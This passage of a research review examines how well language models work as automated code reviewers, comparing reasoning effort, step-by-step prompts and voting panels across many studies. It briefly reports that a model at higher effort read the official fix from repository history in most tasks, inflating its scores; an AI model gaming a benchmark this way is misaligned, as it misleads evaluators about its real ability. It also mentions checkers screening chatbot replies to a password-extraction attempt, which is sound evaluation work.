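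Choosing between two answers is easier than approving or rejecting one. When ten of the reasoning models scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, they gave the right and wrong answers the same score 37% to 60% of the time. A code reviewer usually has only one patch to look at, so accuracy on pairs is a poor guide to the reviewer's false approval rate. Even on pairs, swapping the order of the two answers changed a judge's accuracy by up to 14 points.

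### Reasoning about code and running it

A developer can also make an ordinary model reason for longer by having a program organize its reasoning. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *MCTS-Judge*, used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores many sequences of steps and spends more time on the promising ones. Their judge works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads the task and writes test cases.
2. The judging model checks the code in a series of small steps, each about one aspect of the task, and combines the answers into a verdict.
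3. The model works through some of the test cases line by line, as if it were running the code, and predicts whether the code passes.
4. If the verdict matches this prediction, the program rewards that series of steps. It then tries other series and favors steps that have earned rewards.
5. The program picks one of the series, with better odds for those that earned more reward, and returns its verdict.

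On 100 competition problems, MCTS-Judge raised the accuracy of a small DeepSeek model from 41% to 80%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 75% and used over twice as many tokens, though the count for MCTS-Judge apparently leaves out the tokens GPT-4o used to write the tests. Stronger models gained less; GPT-4o mini, for example, went from 65% to 76% on the same problems.

Much of the gain came from the imagined test runs. Taking a majority vote of the small checks, without search, gave 54% accuracy. Adding search raised accuracy to 65% when rewards were based on the model's agreement with itself, and to 78% when they were based on the imagined runs. The main experiments seem to have given the judge a correct solution to compare with, which a reviewer of new code would not have. Without that solution, the accuracy of a Llama model using this method fell from 72% to 66% on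 one benchmark but stayed at 62% on the competition problems. Wang and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether the judge approved less wrong code or rejected less correct code.

Current reviewers can run code instead of predicting the result, and this may matter more than extra thinking. *SWE-Test* (2026) tested whether GLM-5.1, an open model, could find inputs that make a program fail. With feedback on its attempts, it succeeded 25% of the time at low effort, 28% at medium and 38% at high. Without feedback, the rates were 7%, 3% and 18%, so low effort with feedback did better than high effort without it. Each rate comes from only 60 trials, but the task closely resembles a reviewer's search for the policy that exposes the 365-day bug.

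A reviewer that has the tools may not use them much. Yang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5, the best reviewer on their benchmark, ran code in fewer than 10% of its turns and spent most of the rest reading and searching.

### Starting low and escalating

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, studied models solving tasks rather than reviewing code. Models usually solved more tasks overall at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower effort. On a set of 89 terminal tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol at extra high effort solved 5 tasks that it had failed at high effort, and failed 8 that it had solved. Such reversals happened about as often as chance would predict, so they are weak evidence that extra effort does harm. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, though, the most expensive setting cost up to 42 times as much as the cheapest.

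Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money either. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna made about four times as many model calls with reasoning off as at low effort and cost 4.6 times as much.

Sun and colleagues also found that higher effort can inflate test scores. On a benchmark whose repositories still contained the official fix in their history, GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra high. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra high fell from 77% to 59%. Anyone comparing a reviewer's effort settings therefore needs to keep the official fix out of reach, as Shen and colleagues did. Otherwise, the higher settings may score better only because the reviewer found the answer more often.

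Sun and colleagues started each task at the lowest effort and moved to the highest only after an outside check showed the attempt had failed. This solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest effort, and usually cost less. Letting the model choose its own effort from the task description was not consistently better than choosing at random.

A code reviewer cannot easily use this method, because no outside check shows when its verdict is wrong. The nearest equivalent is to review every patch at low effort, then review the approved ones again at high effort. In the Django study, Opus approved 70 of the 90 patches at low effort, and all 70 would have needed a second review. At average prices, this would have cost about $0.138 per patch, compared with $0.120 for reviewing everything once at high effort, and would have caught only one more wrong patch.

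## Running several reviews and counting votes

A team can run several reviews of the same change and combine their verdicts instead of paying for one longer review. It has to choose how many reviews to run, whether they all use the same model, and how many rejections block the change. The usual rule is a majority, so three of five reviews must reject. The strictest rule blocks the change after a single rejection, and the team can also choose a number in between, such as two of five.

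### Five independent runs

Suppose each run rejects a particular change with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, so knowing one run's verdict doesn't help to predict another's. The chance that at least *t* of *n* runs reject the change is then

P(at least *t* rejections) = the sum, for *j* from *t* to *n*, of C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*)

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* runs out of *n*. For the any-rejection rule, this simplifies to 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

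The table applies the formula to an obvious defect that 90% of runs find, a subtle defect that 30% of runs find, and a correct change that 10% of runs wrongly reject.

| Rule | Obvious defect rejected | Subtle defect rejected | Correct change rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 90% | 30% | 10% |
| Any of five runs | over 99.9% | 83% | 41% |
| Two of five | over 99.9% | 47% | 8% |
| Three of five (majority) | 99% | 16% | 0.9% |
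| All five | 59% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

The majority vote nearly eliminates mistakes on the obvious defect and the correct change, but it catches the subtle defect about half as often as a single run. With nine runs, the catch rate would fall to 10%. Adding runs makes the majority more likely to reach whichever verdict a single run usually gives, and most single runs approve a change with a subtle defect.

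The any-rejection rule catches most subtle defects but rejects four times as many correct changes as a single run does. Requiring two rejections out of five looks like the best compromise here because it beats a single run in every column. That advantage depends heavily on the runs being independent.

Real votes show the same amplification. In one test from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, GPT-OSS-120B judged checklist items about coding agents' work nine times each. On the 80.2% of items it usually judged correctly, a vote of seven was right 99.6% of the time. On the other 19.8%, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and 0% with nine. The 0% is true by definition, because the researchers used the same nine runs to sort the items into these groups.

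### Runs that share a blind spot

Five runs of one model are rarely independent. They have the same training, prompt and information, so they tend to be wrong about the same changes.

As a simple model, suppose the reviewer has a blind spot that hides half of all subtle defects from every run, and each run independently finds 60% of the others. A single run still catches 30% of subtle defects on average, as in the example above, but five runs under the any-rejection rule catch far fewer than in that example. The last column shows the extreme case, in which every run finds the same 30% and misses the rest.

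| Rule | Every defect found by 30% of runs | Half never found, half found by 60% of runs | Same 30% found by every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Any of five runs | 83% | 49% | 30% |
| Two of five | 47% | 46% | 30% |
| Three of five | 16% | 34% | 30% |

With the blind spot, even a hundred runs could catch at most half of the defects. The majority vote catches more defects than it did without the blind spot, because most runs now find each defect outside it. In the extreme case, where every run finds the same defects, five runs give the same result as one under any voting rule.

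Correlated errors also change the false rejection rate. If every run rejects the same 10% of correct changes, perhaps because the model always flags the refund function for not handling policies of zero length, the any-rejection rule rejects 10% of correct changes instead of the 41% for independent errors. But a majority vote also rejects 10%, so it no longer reduces false rejections.

Blind spots can have several causes. If the rule about the actual length of the policy year is in a document that the reviewer never receives, none of the runs can check the code against it. The model may also lack professional knowledge, such as the diagnosis-code rule that four models missed in all 20 of Zietsman's runs. Or it may overlook the same detail each time, as seems to have happened in the five votes that approved the Django patch with the `(True, False)` guard.

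### How much repeated reviews vary

Voting can help only if the verdicts sometimes differ. In the Django study, Opus repeated 20 high-effort reviews, 11 of them on wrong patches, and none of the verdicts changed. Extra votes may therefore only repeat many of its false approvals.

Twenty repeats are too few to settle this. The data are consistent with up to about 16% of verdicts changing on a repeat. At that rate, if every verdict were equally likely to change, the any-rejection rule with five runs would catch over a third of the wrong patches that a single run usually approves. Shen and colleagues did not repeat any Sonnet or Haiku reviews and left voting for a later study.

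Other reviewers have been much less consistent. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) ran a security pipeline ten times on each of 26 prompts, using several Claude models. On average, about 81% of runs reached the most common verdict for the prompt. In *VeeReview* (2026), an open Qwen model scored 19 pull requests three times each. The three overall scores matched for only 5 pull requests and differed by at least a full point for 10.

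A model can repeat the same bias in every run, as *Bias in the Loop* (2026) points out, so a consistent reviewer can still be wrong. When runs differ, the extra findings may not be real. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from the security company Snyk, repeated each model's scan of JavaScript code five times. Of the 158 known vulnerabilities the models found at least once, 134 (85%) appeared in all five scans. Of the 161 other problems they reported, only 22 (14%) appeared in all five, and 80 appeared just once.

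If most of those other reports are false, a majority vote would remove many of them, while the any-rejection rule would keep them all. But "known" here means Snyk's scanner had reported the vulnerability, so some of the others may be real problems the scanner missed.

### Pooling eight readings of the same code

The most informative test of repeated code reviews is in Dong's *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote solutions to short Python tasks from extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP. Dong tested reviewers on 110 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and on 150 that passed both. GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed each solution eight times, seeing the requirement, the visible tests and the code. Dong used an any-rejection rule, which rejects a solution if any review reports a fault serious enough to block the code.

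One reading caught 10.7% of the wrong solutions, and eight caught 30.0%. The eighth reading still added 1.9 percentage points, so further readings would probably have caught a few more. But if the readings had been independent and every wrong solution equally hard to catch, eight would have caught about 60%. The eight readings also rejected 16.0% of the correct solutions between them.

Dong also tested larger pools and a set of scientific programs, for which the reviewer saw no tests.

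| Code and number of readings | Wrong programs rejected | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks, 8 readings by one model | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Short tasks, 20 readings by three model families | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Scientific code, 1 reading | 61.7% | 19.8% |
| Scientific code, 8 readings by one model | 72.8% | 36.0% |

On the short tasks, going from 8 readings to 20 improves the approved code only slightly. If 20% of incoming changes are wrong, 17.2% of the changes approved after 8 readings are wrong, compared with 16.8% after 20. The share of rejections that are mistaken rises from 68% to 75%.

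A comparison with random rejection leads to a similar conclusion. Going from 8 readings to 20 lowered the false approval rate from 70% to 52%. Random rejections that raised the false rejection rate to the same 36.0% would have lowered it to 53%. On the scientific code, the extra seven readings did slightly better than chance, reducing false approvals from 38% to 27%, compared with 31% for random rejection.

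Repeating a review helps even less when the model's output is chosen with almost no randomness. The Claude reviewers in the study ran at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely next token nearly every time. One of them changed its verdict between readings on only 3 of the 110 wrong solutions, so its later readings added almost nothing.

A stronger model or a better instruction seems more useful than extra readings. With four readings each on the short tasks, GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort caught 11.5 percentage points more of the wrong solutions than Terra did, and it rejected about as many correct ones. In a separate test, Dong added an instruction to "find what the visible tests do not cover". The reviewer then rejected 25 of 56 wrong solutions in a single reading, up from 10. The rejection rate for correct solutions rose by about 12.5 points, though that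 estimate is very uncertain. Both comparisons were exploratory, but a team could easily try either change before paying for eight readings.

Some of the missed defects may not be fair tests. The first three model families missed 57 of the 110 wrong solutions in every reading. Two models later judged that in 44 of these cases the requirement did not specify the behavior that the hidden tests checked for. One of the two was the agent that had run the study, and no person checked the ratings. If the ratings are right, no number of votes could reliably catch these defects, and many of these solutions should not have been labeled wrong.

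### Letting a minority block the change

A threshold below half should catch more mistakes than a majority vote while rejecting less than the any-rejection rule. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 14 models, but the models judged comments about code instead of the code itself. Language models had written feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. The 14 models decided whether each comment was valid, and the researchers compared their votes with human experts' labels.

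Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. A majority vote did no better, catching 19.2% of the invalid comments. When 4 rejections out of 14 were enough to reject a comment, the panel caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones.

This was a modest improvement. About 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so among 1,000 comments the four-vote rule would reject about 23 invalid comments and 42 valid ones, and let through about 52 invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone rejected more of the invalid comments, 53.5%, but it also rejected 16.2% of the valid ones.

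Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of four using the same human labels they used to measure the result, so the threshold may work less well on new comments. They chose it to get the best estimates of how often each model's feedback was valid, not to catch the most invalid comments.

Their panel shows why a team has to decide in advance how to count a run that returns no usable verdict. About 9.7% of the judgments were initially missing, often because a model had not followed the output format. A missing vote counts as a rejection under a rule that requires a set number of approvals, and as an approval under one that requires a set number of rejections. Recovering some of the missing votes changed the majority rule's accuracy a lot but hardly changed the four-rejection rule's.

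The best evidence for the any-rejection rule comes from work on mathematical proofs. In preliminary tests, *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) found majority voting "basically ineffective", while rejecting a proof if any run found an error worked better as the number of runs grew. This is because a run seldom finds an error in a proof, but when it reports one, the report is usually well founded, so false rejections are rare.

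That second condition often fails in code review, where Jin and Chen's reviewers rejected a quarter or more of the correct functions even with a plain prompt. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) examines voting rules when a team also limits how many correct solutions it is willing to reject. With 16 judgments per solution, the any-rejection rule broke the limit in many settings. In some of those settings, a rule that required all 16 judgments to reject stayed within the limit and caught 20% to 33% of the wrong solutions. In other settings, the any-rejection rule stayed within the limit and caught 83% of the wrong solutions. The right threshold depends on the reviewer, and a team can't find it from the binomial formula alone.

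### A vote that lowered accuracy

Majority voting can also make false rejections more common. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, asked models to check worked solutions to simple equations such as 4*x* + 7 = 2*x* − 5. Some solutions took an unusual route, such as doubling both sides first. Each model judged whether the final answer was correct and whether every step was valid.

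On the unusual solutions, one run of the open model GPT-OSS 20B judged the final answer correctly 76.3% of the time, compared with 32.0% for a majority vote of seven runs. Accuracy on the steps fell from 54.1% to 31.1%. Mazdarani and Toxtli conclude that voting stabilizes systematic mistakes, such as rejecting any solution that looks unfamiliar. A code reviewer biased toward familiar fixes could make the same mistake on a correct but unusual patch.

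Voting can't explain the whole drop on final answers. When a vote of seven is wrong, at most three of the runs were right. So if the vote is right 32% of the time, at most 61% of the individual runs were right, well below the single run's 76.3%. The single run was deterministic, while the seven voting runs had some randomness. That difference, or something else in the setup, must account for at least 15 points of the 44-point drop.

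Voting also helped in some cases. After training on similar problems, the open model Qwen3-14B correctly located the first error in an unusual solution, or reported that there was none, 44.9% of the time with one run and 81.7% with seven votes. The test used equations rather than code, but the results suggest that a team should check what its reviewer gets wrong before adding votes.

### Different models, similar mistakes

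Using different models helps avoid a shared blind spot only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Models from different developers have more mistakes in common than one might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices among the three wrong options. Some of this agreement may arise only because certain wrong options are tempting, and people might well agree on those too. But more accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies.

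Kim and colleagues also used individual models to grade the others. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked mistakes they shared as correct. A reviewer that would have divided by 365 may likewise approve another model's code that does so.

When reviewers can only approve or reject, two wrong verdicts on the same change always match. The useful measure is therefore whether reviewers are wrong about the same changes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven companies and converted the result into a number of independent votes, with a formula from survey statistics:

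effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, from 0 if their errors are unrelated to 1 if they always make the same errors. Kohli measured a φ of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more similar judges could never raise that above 2.6. In the earlier example where half the subtle defects are in a blind spot, φ is 0.43, and five runs are worth about 1.8 independent ones.

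The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two related sets of questions, the best judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, though a team would need labeled examples to know in advance which judge was best.

Unanimous votes were also weaker evidence than they seemed. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts.

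Choosing only one model from each company did not help, because the seven best judges from different companies were worth just 1.9 votes. Step-by-step reasoning increased the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Chain-of-thought reviewing and voting may therefore help less together than each does separately, so a team that combines them should test the combination.

Many of Kohli's items were ambiguous, and the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. This explains little of the correlation, because the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli notes that the correlation may differ in code review. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a correlation of 0.21 in another panel, which made ten judges worth about 3.5 votes. The correlation was stronger among the most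 accurate models, which a team would most want to use.

### Tests of mixed reviewers

Using different models as reviewers still helps. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), one review by the model that wrote the work and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the writing model. Both pairs found fewer errors than they would have if their reviews had been independent. Small outside models were poor reviewers, but two reviews by strong outside models did not differ significantly from the mixed pair, so the gain may not require a review by the writing model.

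A small experiment by the blogger clementzach also found an advantage in having a different model review the code. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite wrote and reviewed solutions to about 400 short Python tasks. When a model reviewed its own code, its odds of finding a bug were about a third lower than when it reviewed the other model's code. Telling the reviewer to be creative instead of cautious had about half as much effect. Neither change significantly reduced the share of programs that were wrong after the reviewers fixed what they found.

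Which model reviews which can matter more than whether the writer and reviewer are different models. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, the reviewer could rewrite the code. Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 26 of the wrong programs that Codex (GPT-5.5) had written and broke 5 correct ones. Codex fixed 3 of Claude's wrong programs and broke 13 correct ones. Claude's drafts were better to begin with, so Codex had fewer wrong programs to fix and more correct ones to break. The direct comparison between the two directions was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

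Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, tested what one outside vote adds to a panel. The panel was seven answers from one model to the same math problem, each scored as right or wrong. Shu replaced one of the seven with a verdict from another model. The swap can change the result only when the vote is 4 to 3, which happened on about one problem in ten.

Adding a strong model to a weaker model's panel raised accuracy on these close votes by 24.2 points, or about 2.5 points over all problems. When the two models swapped roles, accuracy on close votes fell by 11.2 points. After the swap, the panel was already right on 38 of the 51 close votes, so the weaker outside model had more chances to overturn a correct result than to fix a wrong one.

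In a small test on code, the outside model was about as accurate overall as the panel, at about 87%, but it was right on only 36% of the close votes, where accuracy fell by 24.5 points. There were only 14 such votes, from 9 tasks, so the test shows that this harm is possible but not how common it is. The loss in the math test also shrank to 0.9 points, and was no longer significant, when Shu counted votes for each actual answer instead of grouping all wrong answers together. That correction matters less for a code reviewer with two possible verdicts, because all wrong votes on a change are the same.

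*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) reports similar substitutions on three code benchmarks. Replacing a vote helped only in close decisions, and simpler single-judge methods did better than the panel. A team should therefore compare a mixed panel with its best single reviewer, not just its average one.

An evaluation should also compare the mixed panel with repeated runs of one model. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes giving the same review task to two model families, each of which reported problems the other had not. But nobody had run either family twice, so the differences could have been ordinary variation between runs. The two reviewers also had different budgets, and only one could run code.

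Reviewers should vote before they see one another's opinions, whatever the mix of reviewers. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), which used seven models from seven companies to judge 600 short programs, reports that a single round of debate erases the disagreement that makes a panel useful.

### Testing a voting rule on real runs

A team could measure how often its reviewer rejects wrong code and how often it rejects correct code, then put the two averages into the binomial formula to predict how accurate a vote will be. The prediction will usually be too optimistic, because a vote still passes the wrong changes that most runs approve, and the averages don't show how many of those there are.

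Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, compared such averages with a separate approval rate for each output. In one experiment, six checkers judged a chatbot's replies to a user who was trying to extract a password, and a reply needed four approvals. The researchers predicted an unsafe rate among accepted replies of 2.2% using averages and 4.2% using individual rates. The measured rate among 1,000 accepted replies was 3.2%. They also estimate that enough checkers could reduce the rate to one in a trillion, but this is hard to believe from 50 sample replies, since nearly every checker might approve a rarer kind of unsafe reply.

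Testing the rules on real votes is safer. The team can run the reviewer ten times on each program in its test set, apply each rule to every possible group of five of those runs, and average the results. This compares all the thresholds on the same runs and does not require the runs to be independent. The team should choose the threshold on one part of the test set and measure both error rates on another.

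The comparison should include a single run that costs about as much as the whole vote. At the average prices in the Django study, five low-effort reviews by Opus would cost $0.22, nearly twice as much as one high-effort review. Running the reviews one after another reduces the cost, because the program can stop once the remaining votes cannot change the result. A majority vote of five can approve a change after three runs, but a rule that rejects a change on any single rejection needs all five runs to approve one.

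## Studies that compare the methods on the same code

Nobody seems to have published a study that gives checklist, chain-of-thought and voting reviewers the same obvious and subtle bugs, along with correct code, and counts the wrong programs each reviewer approves. That comparison is needed to find out which method helps most with subtle bugs. Shen and colleagues say their effort study is the first of a series, and that later studies will vary the reviewer's skills and use votes among several reviewers. In Claude Code, the program they used, skills are written instructions that the model can load, so they could include a checklist. Neither follow-up appears to have come out yet.

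The available comparisons are partial. The closest to a full comparison tests reasoning and voting on the same hardware designs. Another compares a list of known weaknesses with step-by-step prompts in security review. Dong's study of pooled readings varied the number of readings, the instruction and the model on the same Python tasks.

### Reasoning and voting on hardware designs

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The test set has 114 pairs of short modules, and each pair has a correct and a buggy version of the same design. Language models wrote 97 of the buggy modules while attempting a task, and engineers planted the bugs in the other 17. Each reviewer saw a specification and one module at a time, and could not run anything.

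When the models gave a verdict and then a short reason, 11 of the 12 approved at most 3.5% of the buggy modules. Their false rejection rates varied far more. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% of the correct modules and GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8%, often because it misapplied a language rule or invented a requirement. Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged about 97% of all modules correctly.

Mahmud then moved the verdict from the beginning of the review to the end and changed nothing else, a test that earlier work on reasoning had left out. In a separate change, Mahmud asked the model to trace the circuit's behavior step by step. The table shows false approvals, then false rejections, for the three models that improved most with both changes.

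| What the reviewer writes | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, short reason | 1.8% / 58.8% | 2.6% / 53.5% | 3.5% / 38.6% |
| Verdict, step-by-step trace | 3.5% / 61.4% | 3.5% / 58.8% | 1.8% / 34.2% |
| Short reason, verdict | 10.5% / 33.3% | 13.2% / 23.7% | 2.6% / 27.2% |
| Step-by-step trace, verdict | 8.8% / 19.3% | 14.0% / 18.4% | 3.5% / 15.8% |

Moving the verdict to the end reduced false rejections in all three models. Adding a trace after the verdict made the reviews about three times as long but hardly changed their accuracy. Across all 12 models, 15 of the original reviews contained a verdict followed by an argument for the opposite one. For example, Gemma approved a module that was supposed to compute the logical function XNOR, then wrote that it computed XOR and was buggy. The models got all 15 right when the reasoning came first.

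Mahmud presents this mainly as a gain in accuracy, which obscures the fact that the models also approved more buggy code. With both changes, GPT-4.1 approved 10 buggy modules instead of 2, and GPT-4.1 mini approved 16 instead of 3. The increase for the mini model is too large to be explained by chance. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model that already missed many bugs, had its false approval rate rise from 26.3% to 36.0%.

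Most teams would still accept this trade. If 20% of incoming changes were wrong and GPT-4.1's rates held, reasoning first would prevent 316 false rejections per 1,000 changes and add 14 false approvals. It also made GPT-4.1 much better at telling correct code from buggy code, not just more lenient. Approving some of the model's rejections at random until the false rejection rate fell to 19.3% would have raised its false approval rate to about 68%. But a team that wants step-by-step reasoning to catch more bugs would be disappointed with either GPT-4.1 model. Gemma did better with reasoning, approving no more buggy modules than it did without it and rejecting fewer than half as many correct ones.

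The strongest reviewers had little room to improve. Haiku missed two fewer bugs but rejected two more correct modules. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved slightly on both measures and judged 98.2% of the modules correctly.

Voting did not improve accuracy. Mahmud ran three of the models five times each, with some randomness, and took the majority verdict. Compared with one deterministic run, accuracy stayed the same for one model and fell by 0.4 and 1.3 points for the others. All five runs agreed on at least 93% of the modules. GPT-5.4's majority verdict was wrong on 38 modules. The vote was unanimous on 28 of these, so no voting threshold could have corrected those 28.

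When Mahmud chose a panel of three models from different companies using some of the designs and tested it on the rest, the panel judged 97.4% of the modules correctly, the same as the best single model. The best panel chosen in hindsight reached 98.2%, or two more of the 228 modules, and Gemini alone matched that score when it reasoned first. Disagreement between models was more useful, as a sign of which modules to check. Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 219 modules and were wrong on only two of them, so a team could send the other nine to a simulator.

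Mahmud's data also include a mutant with a single change for 42 of the designs, which allows a rough comparison of easier and harder bugs. Across the 12 models, reviewers missed the mutant in 9 of 504 cases and the main-set bug in the same design in 28 of 504. This supports the suspicion that simple mutants make reviewers look more reliable than they are.

The other comparison uses a "hard" group of 22 pairs, in which at least half of the reviewers misjudged one of the two modules. Mean accuracy was 86% on the full set and 67% on this group. Some of that drop is automatic because Mahmud chose the pairs based on the same reviewers' mistakes. Most of the mistakes were rejections of correct modules, so subtle bugs are not the main reason these pairs count as hard. Still, all four bugs that Haiku missed in the full set are in this group, so its false approval rate there is 18.2%. Reasoning before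 judging raised accuracy on the hard pairs for most models, but Mahmud reports only accuracy for that test, so it is unclear whether the models caught more bugs.

### A list of weaknesses against step-by-step prompts

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs*, compared chain-of-thought prompts with something close to a checklist. Their test set has 534 files from OpenStack, which runs cloud computing services, and Qt, a toolkit for building applications. About half are in Python and the rest in C or C++. Human reviewers had found at least one security defect in every file. The median file is 815 lines long, and the models were given each file without the rest of the project.

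Seven models reviewed the files with five prompts. Two prompts used the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses. One only told the model to refer to the CWE, and the other listed ten broad categories from it. The chain-of-thought prompt had the model first write the missing surrounding files, guided by the commit message (the author's description of the change), and then review the original file. The researchers suspected that these invented files made the reviews worse, so they gave DeepSeek-R1 a sixth prompt with only the commit message and an instruction to think step by step.

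People rated the answers. In the table, "found" means the answer at least pointed toward the known defect, and "no help" means it reported no defects or failed to do the task.

| Prompt | GPT-4: found | GPT-4: no help | DeepSeek-R1: found | DeepSeek-R1: no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.5% | 57.9% | 11.9% | 32.8% |
| Names the project | 8.6% | 62.9% | 9.1% | 26.1% |
| Mentions CWE | 8.9% | 45.3% | 8.9% | 25.4% |
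| Lists ten CWE categories | 12.9% | 41.1% | 10.9% | 26.6% |
| Invent the missing files, then review | 10.3% | 51.1% | 9.7% | 40.2% |
| Commit message, step by step | not tested | not tested | 12.3% | 31.3% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the list worked best for GPT-4 and the commit message with step-by-step guidance for DeepSeek-R1. The GPT-4 result is fairly convincing, since the list beat the other prompts in both groups of languages. The DeepSeek-R1 result is not convincing, because its best prompt beat the basic one by only 0.4 percentage points, or about 2 of the 503 files the model could process. The list did better than that prompt on the Python files alone, as did the basic prompt on the 57 files short enough for every model. The winning prompt also added both the commit message and the step-by-step guidance, so even a clear gain would not show that the guidance caused it.

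Every file has a defect, so an answer that reports none is a false approval. The "no help" column counts these answers together with failed attempts, so GPT-4's false approval rate was at most 57.9% with the basic prompt and 41.1% with the list.

Even that improvement is smaller than it looks. The answers missing from the table named some other defect, which the raters could not confirm. With the list, GPT-4's share of unhelpful answers fell by 16.8 percentage points, but the share that found the known defect rose by only 4.4 points. The other 12.4 points were reports of other defects. When the prompt mentioned CWE, DeepSeek-R1 gave fewer unhelpful answers but also found the known defect less often. It would still seem to have improved if a gate blocked every file with a reported defect. The study included no clean files, so its results cannot show how often the list would lead a model to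 reject correct code.

The models are also old, so the low detection rates are weak evidence about current reviewers. The GPT-4 version dates from May 2024 and the DeepSeek-R1 version from May 2025, and the other five models, which include GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, performed worse. Each model reviewed each file three times with each prompt, but the researchers averaged the scores instead of combining the answers into a vote.

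### A second look for missed bugs

In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) compared a reviewer that reads a change once with one that goes back over its own review. They started from bugs in SWE-bench Verified and traced each to the pull request that introduced it. They then used a language model to filter out bugs that a careful review could not reasonably have caught, which left 174 pull requests.

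The single-pass reviewer read the diff and its description and wrote comments. The other reviewer used Reflexion, a method in which a model criticizes and revises its own work. It was prompted to look for bugs it had missed and to improve its existing comments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the comments into those that identified the known bug, other valid suggestions and noise.

The second look raised the number of known bugs found from 47 to 57 with GPT-5.2 and from 32 to 48 with the smaller GPT-5-mini. The share of useful comments fell from 84% to 66% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 48% for GPT-5-mini. The published rates imply about 16 additional noise comments for each additional bug that GPT-5.2 found, and about 35 for GPT-5-mini.

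With Reflexion, GPT-5.2 made fewer valid suggestions about other matters and more worthless ones. The extra noise did not come from a longer review, because the model wrote roughly 1,120 comments with Reflexion and 1,320 without it. A model that has to find something it missed may report a bug even when there is none. Pereira and colleagues give this explanation for the smaller model's results.

The experiment does not separate the effect of the second look from the effect of the instruction to find missed bugs. Dong's reviewer caught many more wrong solutions in a single reading when given a similar instruction, so a fair test of Reflexion would give the single-pass reviewer that instruction too. The test would also need pull requests without known bugs, since every pull request in the set had introduced a bug and neither reviewer gave a verdict.

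### What each step added in a company's reviewer

In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured the parts of a system that reviews C++ code at Kuaishou, a short-video company. The test set consists of past changes whose faults cost the company money, and the reported percentages imply that there were 45 such changes. The table follows the system's main stages when Llama 3.1 405B is given code that shows how the changed variables are used. The first three rows are averages of three runs.

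| Stage | Costly bugs found | Comments that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, all comments | 37.0% | 94.4% |
| Remove comments that the reviewer rates as nitpicks or fake problems | 33.3% | 92.0% |
| Keep the five most serious | 25.9% | 90.2% |
| Merge the comments of three reviewers | 31.1% | 87.8% |
| Have a validator check the merged comments | 20.0% | 75.4% |

The filters removed many false alarms, but also almost half of the bugs that a single reviewer had found. The validator alone discarded 5 of the 14 bugs that reached it. Three out of four comments that remained after filtering were still false alarms.

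The merging stage works like a vote, because it drops any comment that only one of the three reviewers made. Lu and colleagues also tested a single reviewer. Three reviewers found 14 bugs before validation and 9 after it, while one reviewer found 12 and 5. Three reviewers also had a higher false alarm rate, at 88% compared with 83% before validation and 75% compared with 69% after it. Requiring agreement should reduce false alarms, so perhaps the three reviewers, which all ran the same model, tended to make the same mistakes.

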